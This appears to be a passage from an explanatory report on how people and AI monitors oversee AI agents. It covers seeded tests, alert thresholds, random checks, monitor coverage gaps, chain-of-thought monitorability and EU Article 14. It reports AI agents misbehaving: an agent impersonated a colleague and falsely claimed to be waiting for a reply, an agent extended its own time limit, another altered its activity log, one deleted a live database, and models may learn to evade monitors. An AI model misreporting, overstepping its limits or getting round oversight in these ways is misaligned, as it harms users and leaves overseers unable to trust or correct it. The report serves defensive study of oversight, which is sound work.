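| Report | The same, without revealing the test | How many the reviewer escalates |
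| Stop in time | The same, with responders unaware | How many somebody stops before a real action would have finished |

The planted actions must be unable to run, as in Anthropic's experiment with testers. The team also needs to know how long the real action would take, or it cannot tell whether a reviewer responded in time.

Suppose the invented team plants 1,000 harmful actions among its alerts. Reviewers recognise 450 and escalate 300 of those, and somebody stops 90 of the escalated actions in time. N is 45 per cent, R is 67 per cent and T is 30 per cent. With a detector that catches 80 per cent, the team stops 7 per cent of harmful actions, below the 18 per cent it had assumed. The team can also see that most of the shortfall comes from slow responses and missed problems, and little from reviewers failing to escalate problems they recognise.

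A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many problems reviewers catch. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which AI reviewers identified 10 of 12 planted defects. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their hit rate ran from 55 to 95 per cent, so they could have been mediocre or excellent. Even with 100 planted problems and a hit rate of 60 per cent, the interval would extend about ten percentage points either side.

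Comparing individual reviewers takes more planted problems. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, need a more precise score, which took 159 to 324 images depending on the period. If the invented team planted problems at the airport's rate, it would add about 44 to its alerts each day and need 23 working days to give each of its ten reviewers 100.

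### How seeded tests mislead

Planting problems changes the hit rate it is meant to measure. The team's real alerts include four harmful actions a day, so adding 44 planted ones makes problems about 12 times as common. Reviewers should miss a smaller share of problems when they see them more often. Airports use the method partly for this benefit, which lasts while the planting continues. The measured hit rate will be higher than the true rate for any period or team without planted problems.

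Reviewers may also recognise planted items as fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 professional screeners on images from an airport's system. About one in six planted images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Screeners found these badly aligned items more easily, but excluding them would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. The effect could be larger when reviewing agents if the person who writes the tests has a recognisable style, or if every planted command comes from a run with no history.

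Reusing planted images causes a related problem, because screeners may learn them. Over the years, the airport's screeners came to find more than 90 per cent of the planted images, of which the airport had to replace only about a tenth each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, the test also stops distinguishing good screeners from average ones, so Buser and colleagues recommend then replacing the easiest images.

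In covert tests, screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than they found of the planted images. A review team's score on planted problems is therefore probably an upper limit on how well it does with real ones. The score is more reliable for comparing reviewers, or for tracking changes over time if the tests stay equally hard.

Covert tests can overstate performance if staff recognize them. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined tests at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers in the United States. Checkpoint screeners consistently did better when local airport staff ran the tests than when headquarters teams ran the same ones. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that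 colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. A separate headquarters office avoided such leaks by testing several checkpoints at once and leaving after the first round, because word would spread. A manager who plants problems in a small team's alerts has the same difficulty keeping the tests secret.

The choice of test matters even more than its secrecy. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams had got past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' 4 per cent success rate isn't directly comparable with the European scores, because the teams were deliberately trying to beat the system and some of the failures involved body searches. But it shows that screeners who score well on familiar threats can do much worse against an inventive opponent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a test closer to the undercover one, in which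 a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses in code, and reports the share of attempts that its oversight detects. The paper cautions that such an experiment measures what the oversight can do, not exactly what it achieves in daily work.

A hit rate also does not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who escalated every alert would score 100 per cent. The airport's system did not record false alarms in a usable form, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. A review team can measure false alarms by planting harmless actions that look suspicious alongside the harmful ones, as the audit of 12 defects did with a clean version of each program.

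Finally, a test should record the step where each failure happened. American testers had to attribute every failure to a screener's lack of knowledge, lack of skill or failure to take a procedure seriously. The headquarters testers GAO observed said they chose one of these by default after ruling out the other two. A review team has better evidence because its software can log whether the reviewer opened, marked and escalated the alert, and when somebody responded.

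Even accurate results are useful only if someone acts on them. Starting in 2015, one of the agency's testing offices submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, the agency had not formally resolved any of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work on them.

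## Automated systems that decide what a person sees

In the example of the ten reviewers, adding a detector raised the share of harmful actions stopped from 0.8 to 18 per cent, so most of that team's oversight depends on software.

### Cameras that raise their own alarms

Control rooms have also tried using software to choose which cameras operators see. Video analytics typically compares each frame with a learned picture of the empty scene, groups the pixels that differ into objects and tracks them from frame to frame. When it detects a rule violation, such as a person crossing a certain line or a bag lying unattended for two minutes, it brings up that camera for an operator.

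France tried this on a large scale around the 2024 Paris Olympics, when a temporary law allowed software to monitor public cameras for eight kinds of event, including fires, crowd surges and abandoned objects. An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux found that the software's performance varied widely with the type of event and the camera's position. The software raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects on the national railway's cameras. About 62 per cent were false and only 21 were useful. The other 80 or so were presumably real objects that needed no response, such as a suitcase whose owner had stepped away briefly.

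Measuring how many events the software missed requires knowing how many occurred, not just how many alerts it raised. For a test of face recognition at Mainz railway station in 2006 and 2007, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office therefore asked 200 commuters to act as wanted people. The systems recognised up to about 60 per cent of them in good daylight but only 10 to 20 per cent at night. They also wrongly flagged about 0.1 per cent of passers-by, or 23 people a day. If one person on a real wanted list walked through the station each day, only about one alert in 39 would be correct, even at the daylight recognition rate.

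Neither trial shows whether operators with the software catch more than operators without it. The laboratory results described earlier suggest that the answer depends on whether the software gives false alarms. Students found every change when a marker always pointed to the right photograph, but warning beeps stopped helping drivers once some of the beeps were false.

Analytics should work best where the rule is simple and almost any movement breaks it, as in a fenced yard at night. Some rules for AI agents are as simple, such as one that bans an agent from the live customer database. Software can block every attempt to access it without judging the attempt's purpose. Most of an agent's actions are more like a bag on a station platform, because whether they are a problem depends on the circumstances.

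### A second model reads the run

Developers use a second AI model as a monitor to judge the circumstances. Wang and colleagues discuss a failed run that shows the kind of behavior such a monitor has to assess. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

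A monitor would handle the renaming in roughly these steps:

1. The software around the agent sends the monitor the proposed command, usually with the task and the earlier steps. It may add the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts.
2. The monitor returns a score for how risky or unauthorised the command looks, often with a sentence of explanation.
3. The software compares the score with two thresholds. It allows the command if the score is below the lower one and blocks it if the score is above the upper one.
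4. If the score falls between them, the command waits for a person, who sees the monitor's explanation and the relevant part of the log.

The result depends heavily on what the monitor reads. The command to rename an account looks harmless by itself, because administrators are allowed to do that. It looks wrong only when compared with the task, which was to ask a question. Reading the whole run takes longer, which is one reason to run a quick filter before a slower check, as Claude Code does.

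Some monitors read runs only after the agent has acted, which developers call offline or asynchronous monitoring. This doesn't slow the agent down, but step 3 can then only sort runs into those to ignore and those to investigate.

Blocking an action can also create a new problem if nobody is told about it. Wang and colleagues examined one collection that included 58 failed runs. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent that was coordinating the others, and the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who read only the answers would have thought the agents had finished the task and got it wrong.

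### What OpenAI and Anthropic run

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of internal monitoring followed by a human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it works. The second is a model that reviews the run, the third is an agent that investigates, and the fourth is a further automated investigation. Presumably each layer passes on fewer cases than it receives, so people see only the cases that all four pass on.

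*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week red-teaming exercise on this monitoring by one employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. METR estimated that 99.2 per cent of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). For other internal agents running on OpenAI's stronger models, the estimate was 75 to 94 per cent, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

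Earlier in the year, OpenAI put its coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9 per cent and said that more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The outside estimate of 99.2 per cent would mean eight times as much unmonitored traffic, though the two figures may use different definitions or dates. The outside estimate describes the system as it stood on 21 July, before changes that OpenAI was already making.

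If a monitor recognises 80 per cent of the harmful actions it reads, and it can read 75 per cent of traffic, it flags at most 60 per cent of harmful actions. If it can read 94 per cent of traffic, that limit rises to about 75 per cent. This assumes harmful actions are equally common in the traffic it can't read, which may be optimistic.

Anthropic's experience gives reason to be cautious about that assumption. Its *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring from measures that block actions, such as isolated test environments, classifiers and reviews of pull requests. The company had found several incidents in which its models attacked outside computer systems, and these were part of the reason it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. In a commentary on the report, ai.rud.is (2026) points out that all of these incidents happened in a part of Anthropic's activity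 where monitoring sampled only 0.2 per cent.

At that rate, a single bad transcript has a one in 500 chance of being in the sample. An incident would have to span about 350 transcripts for the sample to have an even chance of including one. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

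According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's staff review only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so the rule that chooses those transcripts matters a great deal.

### Four ways to spend 1,800 checks

Under the simplest rule, reviewers see every action that scores above a fixed threshold. A second rule raises the threshold when reviewers are busy. A third selects actions at random, regardless of score, and a fourth combines random selection with alerts.

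The table compares these using the ten reviewers in the earlier example, who can make 1,800 checks a day. Suppose their agents' work doubles one day to 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The detector still catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless ones, so it raises about 3,000 alerts. The table assumes that the detector's scores for harmful and harmless actions follow normal curves of equal width.

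| Rule | Harmful actions that reviewers open | Harmful actions they do not open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, alerts opened in order of arrival | 4.8 | 3.2 in unopened alerts, 2 with no alert |
| Threshold raised until there are 1,800 alerts | 7.3 | 2.7 with no alert |
| 1,800 actions chosen at random | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 1,600 alerts with the highest scores, 200 random actions | 7.2 | 2.8 with no alert |

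Raising the threshold works much better than keeping it fixed because it has the same effect as opening the highest-scoring alerts first. A team could get the same benefit with a fixed threshold by sorting its queue by score. A manager could then also see from the backlog of 1,200 alerts that the team needs help. With a rising threshold, the queue looks clear on the days when the software lets the most through without review. A team that uses a rising threshold should therefore record it and report it with the number of alerts cleared.

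Turan's simulation shows why a team might want the threshold to respond to load. Turan calculated the best threshold for a reviewer who never tires or makes mistakes. The penalty was 50 points for letting a prohibited action through, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe action. On a deliberately difficult set of actions, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Using a stronger model to score the actions helped only a little. For the tiring reviewer described earlier, the safest share to escalate was only about two-thirds, so the best threshold depends on the reviewer as well as on the penalties.

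### Why some checks should be random

In the table, a team that replaces 200 alerts with random checks catches about one fewer harmful action a week. The random checks would find one of these rare actions about once every six months, so on those numbers they look like a waste of time.

Random checks are useful because they can find kinds of harm that the detector does not recognise. Suppose the agents have started copying customers' details into error logs, in one action out of every 200, and the detector always gives this a low score. Reviewers who open only alerts would never see it. With 200 random checks a day, reviewers have a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one case on the first day and a 99 per cent chance within five days. Planted problems would not reveal it either, unless the person who wrote them had already thought of it.

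Random checks also let a team estimate what its detector misses. If reviewers find k harmful actions in n random checks of unflagged actions, the best estimate of the harmful share is k/n. If they find none, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share is below about 3/n. If they make 200 checks a day for 20 days and find nothing, that limit is 0.075 per cent, or about 74 of the 98,400 unflagged actions each day. A month of clean samples can therefore rule out a common problem, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the detector misses two harmful actions a day or five.

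A team can find more near misses with the same number of checks by sampling more heavily from actions that scored just below the threshold. It might use 100 of its 200 checks on the 1,000 actions in that group and the other 100 on the remaining 97,400, so every action still has some chance of selection. Each problem found in the first group would then add 10 to the estimated total, and each one found in the second would add 974. Because one find in the second group changes the estimate so much, the team should wait for several before drawing firm conclusions.

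Nearly all randomly selected actions are harmless, so reviewers may stop checking them carefully. Mixing these actions unmarked into the alert queue would help, because reviewers would not know which actions had low scores. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitors, alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

### How much review a target requires

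*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of its agents' work a company must have people check to reach the accuracy it needs. The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases of clinical audit, the checking of patients' records against a medical standard. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record and gave a verdict, its evidence and its confidence.

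An oversight policy then decides which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. The researchers look for the cheapest policy that reaches a target on one set of cases. They then test that policy, unchanged, on different cases, because a threshold can look good by luck on the cases used to set it.

GPT-5.4 alone was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To reach 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Clinicians would therefore have to read 96 more cases per 1,000 with GPT-5.4, even though it looks slightly better on an ordinary benchmark.

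A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let a be the agent's accuracy on all cases, e its accuracy on the cases sent for review, and h the reviewers' accuracy on those cases. Each review replaces a chance e of being right with a chance h, so the share of cases that people must review to reach a target is

share reviewed = (target − a) / (h − e).

An agent that is unsure when it is wrong has a low e, because the cases it sends for review contain many of its errors. If it is confident when it is wrong, e is higher and reviewers spend more of their time confirming answers that were already right. The table uses invented figures to show the share of cases that people must review to raise accuracy by six percentage points.

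| Agent's accuracy on cases sent for review | Reviewers right 90% of the time | Reviewers right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | 30% | 60% |

Reviewers' accuracy matters as much as the agent's. Chatrath and colleagues found that the share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points when they assumed reviewers were right 80 per cent of the time instead of 90. If reviewers are no more accurate than the agent on the cases they receive, no amount of review will reach the target.

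That assumption is also the main weakness of the result. The researchers replayed saved runs with an assumed rate of human error, so the figures don't account for fatigue or for reviewers who agree with the agent because it sounds sure. The method also suits frequent errors better than rare ones. These agents were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, so 750 cases contained plenty of mistakes. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful after review, a company would need about 30,000 test cases with no failures.

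### When the monitor makes the agent's mistake

A monitor is most useful when it correctly judges the cases the agent gets wrong. If both run on the same model, or on models trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes. For example, an agent might delete a database because a misleading file name led it to classify the database as a disposable copy. A monitor that reads the same file name may approve the deletion.

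Suppose half of an agent's harmful actions are slips, which the same model would detect on a second check, and half come from mistaken beliefs that the monitor tends to share. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of the slips and 20 per cent of the rest, it catches about 58 per cent overall. A company that tested the monitor only on slips would expect it to catch 95 per cent. Hiring more people to read its alerts would not help, because most of the harmful actions that come from shared mistakes never trigger an alert.

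Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs suggests that agents working together don't check one another well. In 31 per cent of the runs, an agent or tool reported an error, but no response removed it. They conclude that independent judges could have detected most of the failures by reading the evidence that the agents ignored. But a judge's errors must also be independent of the agents' errors, and they may not be if the judge is a second copy of the same model.

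It should help to use a different model for the monitor than for the agent, and to give the monitor information the agent did not have, such as a list of which databases are live. OpenAI has used several monitors on each internal coding run, including older models. An older or smaller model may be less likely to share the agent's mistakes, but it may also be less able to follow what the agent is doing. As with a second human reviewer, a team can find out which effect is larger by measuring how often the second monitor catches what the first one missed.

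Training can also weaken a monitor. If developers reward a model for runs that the monitor does not flag, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the flagged behaviour. When Anthropic built a classifier for its training environments in August, it changed the design to avoid giving the model this incentive.

### Eleven months without a filter

A filter that has stopped working produces no alerts, just like a filter with nothing to find. In May 2025, Anthropic began using classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The classifiers did not run on conversations in which contractors gave feedback on the models until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These conversations were mostly ordinary and did not involve an autonomous agent, but any monitor could fail in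 the same way.

*AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) traces the gap in monitoring to a setting intended for internal tests. The setting turned off blocking and, unintentionally, the records of what the classifier would have flagged. About 50,000 people used the system while the setting was on, and nothing in their conversations could raise an alert for staff to review.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. Staff read the 62 it marked as high-risk, excluding deliberate tests, and found no misuse that had given anyone practical help. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on the scan's accuracy, since people read fewer than one conversation in two million.

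Random checks by people would probably not have revealed the fault, because an ordinary conversation looks the same whether or not a filter has processed it. Two checks that take less work would have been more likely to reveal it. A team can send the filter a planted problem every day and raise an alarm if the filter doesn't flag it. The team can also monitor the number of alerts. In the example with 1,504 alerts on a normal day, a day with none would almost certainly mean that the detector had failed.

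### What a monitor can still read

Monitors that read an agent's chain of thought depend on the agent writing down the reasoning that matters. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities of OpenAI's models that could undermine this monitoring: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. They found that better text prediction and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way, although both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

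Anthropic has the same concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The proposed remedy is to read the model's internal activity directly, as OpenAI's activation probes do. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate this activity into text. But its interpretability team, which develops the tools, said in December 2026 that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

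Less readable reasoning would weaken some kinds of monitoring more than others. A command to delete a shared branch appears in the log whatever the agent wrote beforehand, and a monitor or a person can still block it. Harm made up of ordinary-looking steps, such as copying out customer records a few at a time, would become harder to catch, because the written reasoning may be the only early sign of what the steps are for.

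## Changing what the reviewer is asked to do

Monitoring software selects which actions reach a reviewer, but the reviewer still has to judge them. A company can make those judgments easier by changing the job, starting with how many decisions it involves.

### From 57 requests to five

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. In one of their examples, a developer tells an agent to "refactor the authentication module" (reorganise the code that logs users in). That single task can produce dozens of approval requests.

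The invented counts below show how a company could reduce them. In the first arrangement, the agent needs approval for every action except reading and planning. In the second, the developer approves a plan at the start, software confines the agent to certain folders and systems, and only a short list of actions needs a person's approval.

| Action | Times | Requests without limits | Requests with limits and a plan |
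|---|---|---|---|
| Read files and search the code | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose a plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edit files in the project folder | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Run tests in an isolated environment | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Install outside software | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Change a setting outside the project | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change the live user database | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge the result into the main code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 118 | 57 | 5 |

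The edits need no approval because version control can undo them, and the tests need none because they cannot reach live systems. Three of the four installations are on a list the company has already approved.

A developer who spends five seconds on each of the 57 requests could instead spend 57 seconds on each of the five in the same total time. But the last of the five covers all 30 edits, which take much longer than a minute to read. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and the reviewer sees all the changes together. This makes related changes easier to judge but suits only actions that someone can still undo.

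*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for coding agents that help scientists run large computations. Agents can freely edit the user's workflow and data folders. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. They also need approval to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

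Protecting the settings is a sensible precaution. Passi and Singh report that Sakana AI's automated research system hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A limit is reliable only if software outside the agent's reach enforces it.

Approving a plan has a similar weakness, because a plan only predicts what the agent will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide on permissions, points out that an agent can respect every permission and still go beyond its task. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. To make an approved plan binding, software would have to turn the plan into permissions. If the plan left out the live database, for example, the software would block the agent's access to that database.

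Limits also tend to loosen over time. Wang, Li and Tian warn that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that products have no principled way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database, which they attribute to settings that gave it write access to live systems during development work. Resetting permissions after every task would prevent this build-up, but the reviewer would get a few more requests.

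### When people write the rules themselves

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested standing rules on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on only 10 actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

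| | Decided on every action | Decided on flagged actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so the rules settled little in advance. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on everything. People who had chosen "never" saw no requests of that kind, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. This cannot explain the whole gap, because 31 of 35 people chose "ask" for spending, and 61 per cent of them approved unrequested travel insurance, compared with 35 per cent of the other group. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

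Showing reviewers fewer requests may not lead to better decisions. The group that saw only flagged actions had 10 requests, seven of which were for something the user had not asked for, and still approved 46 per cent of those. However, 18 requests are probably too few to cause approval fatigue, so the experiment does not test the main benefit of going from 57 requests to five.

Some unrequested actions were helpful. In the first group, 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Assignment to the groups was also only partly random, because all later recruits joined the group that wrote rules.

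In the experiment, "never" rules blocked every unrequested action they covered, but Yan had sorted the actions into categories by hand. When an AI model sorted real software tools into similar categories, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped. A limit on which folders or systems an agent can access is easier to enforce than a limit on "deleting things".

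### Showing what an action would do

Reviewers might refuse more harmful requests if they could see what each request would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

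A more useful request would list the files that the command would change or delete. Software can often identify these files by running the command on a copy first. In the case of the deleted branches, the developer would have seen a list of colleagues' branches instead of a pattern for matching names. An agent can't test an email by sending it, so the request should show the recipient and the full text. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action, and add a stronger warning or a second confirmation if they couldn't.

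Reviewers also need records that do not depend on what the agent reports. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking agents' summaries against the raw log of their actions. That check would have exposed the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" and then claimed to be waiting for a reply. The surrounding software should write the log where the agent cannot edit it, since one agent in AISI's test altered the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

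Even with good records, reviewers may not know what to look for. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking them a question before an important approval, such as what assumption the approval rests on. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment often overlooked the risk specific to the task, so it might help to tell them exactly what to check, such as whether the billing program handles a refund correctly.

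Whoever writes that instruction has to think of the risk first. If the agent writes it, it may leave out the same risk it overlooked in the code. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it does not sway them. They propose these techniques without testing them on people who oversee agents, and cite early evidence that users may dislike aids that discourage overreliance. Both techniques take time, so they are practical for five requests a task but not for 1,504 alerts a day.

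### Breaks, rotation and staffing

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help but argue that no interface can fully eliminate the fatigue of long sessions. Their proposals for working conditions resemble older guidance for CCTV control rooms.

Some of that guidance comes from the British government. A guide from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, quoted in the security trade magazine Intersec (2020), warns that 12-hour shifts may bring more fatigue and errors than eight-hour shifts. *Optimising CCTV footage review* (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008), a report for the Home Office, recommends that people searching recordings work alone, without interruptions, and take regular short breaks.

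The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF hosts two more detailed documents, Pikaar's 2015 guidelines and the 2018 draft standard, *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*. Dutch consultancies led the 2015 work, and a Norwegian control-room forum was one of the partners. The table compares these two documents with the proposals for AI agents.

| | Documents hosted by SINTEF | Mitchell and colleagues |
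|---|---|---|
| Length of watch | 20 to 30 minutes of intense watching, then five minutes' rest; up to three hours at low intensity, and six hours a day | Enforced breaks, with no set length |
| Rotation | Consider rotating staff on dull surveillance | Rotate people between tasks, and between work with and without AI |
| Staffing | Estimate the work first, then plan for a 75 or 80 per cent workload | Share long or high-stakes work among several people |
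| Targets | Individual targets can harm the team, especially if they affect pay | Remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and reward good oversight |
| Skills | Train staff to recognise fatigue | The same, plus regular practice without AI |

The control-room guidance is more specific, but the evidence for it is limited. Pikaar grades the evidence for the time limits as moderate and the evidence for applying general job-design principles to camera work as low. Short watches should reduce the vigilance decrement, but that decrement matters less to someone reading a log at their own pace.

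Breaks also reduce capacity. Suppose the ten reviewers in the earlier example rest for five minutes after every 25 minutes of work. In a six-hour shift, they would have a total of 50 hours for checking, enough for 1,500 alerts at two minutes each. Their detector raises 1,504, so the backlog would grow. With 12 reviewers, the load would fall to 84 per cent of capacity.

Staffing ratios depend on what a company counts. Pikaar counts "scenes", sets of related pictures that an operator watches for one purpose. In one example, an operator can cover four trouble spots by checking 30 pictures of each every five minutes, so seven spots need two operators. That leaves 2.5 seconds per picture, enough to glance at a quiet street but not to follow an incident. A review team could similarly count tasks instead of individual actions, but it would need to measure what reviewers catch at the resulting pace.

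Removing output targets will not help much if the workload stays the same. Ten people with 1,504 alerts to clear have about two minutes per alert, whether or not a manager sets a quota. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay constant, which could reveal this pressure. They acknowledge that the data could become a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to improve their numbers. For example, a reviewer could leave a request open for longer before approving it.

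Distractions may be easier to fix. The draft standard recommends adding a second, non-visual task to relieve dull surveillance, but avoiding secondary tasks during work that needs concentration. Reading an agent's code needs concentration, and a developer who does it while four other agents wait for answers works in nearly the opposite of the conditions that Hillstrom and colleagues recommend.

Mitchell and colleagues fear a loss of skills, which regular practice without AI is meant to prevent. The idea is plausible, but they offer no trial showing that such practice improves oversight. Practice with frequent problems and immediate feedback has better support, because it improved people's searches for rare weapons in the baggage experiments.

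### Who may stop an agent, and who checks the checker

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, expertise and authority to intervene. One way to give them authority is to let any reviewer pause any agent, while only a named owner can restart it. Reviewers then don't have to persuade anyone before acting, and a mistaken pause usually causes only a short delay. Some tasks, such as moving records between databases, are dangerous to leave half finished, so the pause needs to leave the system in a safe state.

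Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. A developer supervising their own agent does not meet this condition, because they want the work finished. Requiring an independent reviewer for every action would be very expensive, but a company could require one for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as a change to the live user database.

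It could also have two people check those actions. Whether this helps depends on how they divide the effort. Take the earlier assumptions that a fifth of harmful actions look innocent to everyone, and that each minute of checking halves the number of the others still unnoticed:

| Who checks | Harmful actions noticed |
|---|---|
| One person for two minutes | 60% |
| Two people for two minutes each | 75% |
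| One person for four minutes | 75% |
| Two people for one minute each | 60% |

On these assumptions, a second reviewer adds only their extra reviewing time. If each relies on the other and halves their effort, the pair does no better than one person. A second reviewer with different knowledge could help more than the table suggests. For example, a database specialist might see the problem with some actions that look innocent to a programmer. Having each reviewer record their decision before seeing the other's should at least stop the second from simply agreeing with the first.

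### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. The rule covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so it doesn't apply to most coding agents.

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

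- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

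Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised on a station camera, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act so that they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law, such as AI in lifts. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

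If the ten reviewers oversaw agents that screen job applications and stopped 18 per cent of harmful actions, they could probably meet much of Article 14 on paper. They could learn the system's limits, receive training on automation bias and press a stop button. The article sets no minimum for coverage, hit rate or response time.

It is much more doubtful that reviewers oversee the agents "effectively" when 82 per cent of harmful actions get past them. A regulator could reasonably say that this level of oversight does not match the risk to applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected. A team that relied on random checks would have an even weaker case. However, safeguards built into the system also count under the article, so a company could strengthen its case by restricting what the agents may decide without a person. The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying these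 requirements, which could clarify the standard.

### Whether the duty creates false assurance

Passi and Singh argue that an approval prompt or pause button can make a system look supervised even when the overseer lacks the conditions needed to act. The overseer then becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. In the example, a reviewer with two minutes per alert could approve a discriminatory rejection, and the company could cite that approval as proof of human control.

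This is a serious objection to Article 14's second requirement, because knowing about automation bias does not give a reviewer time to check. The objection is weaker against the duties to give reviewers authority and a way to stop the system, which camera operators usually lacked.

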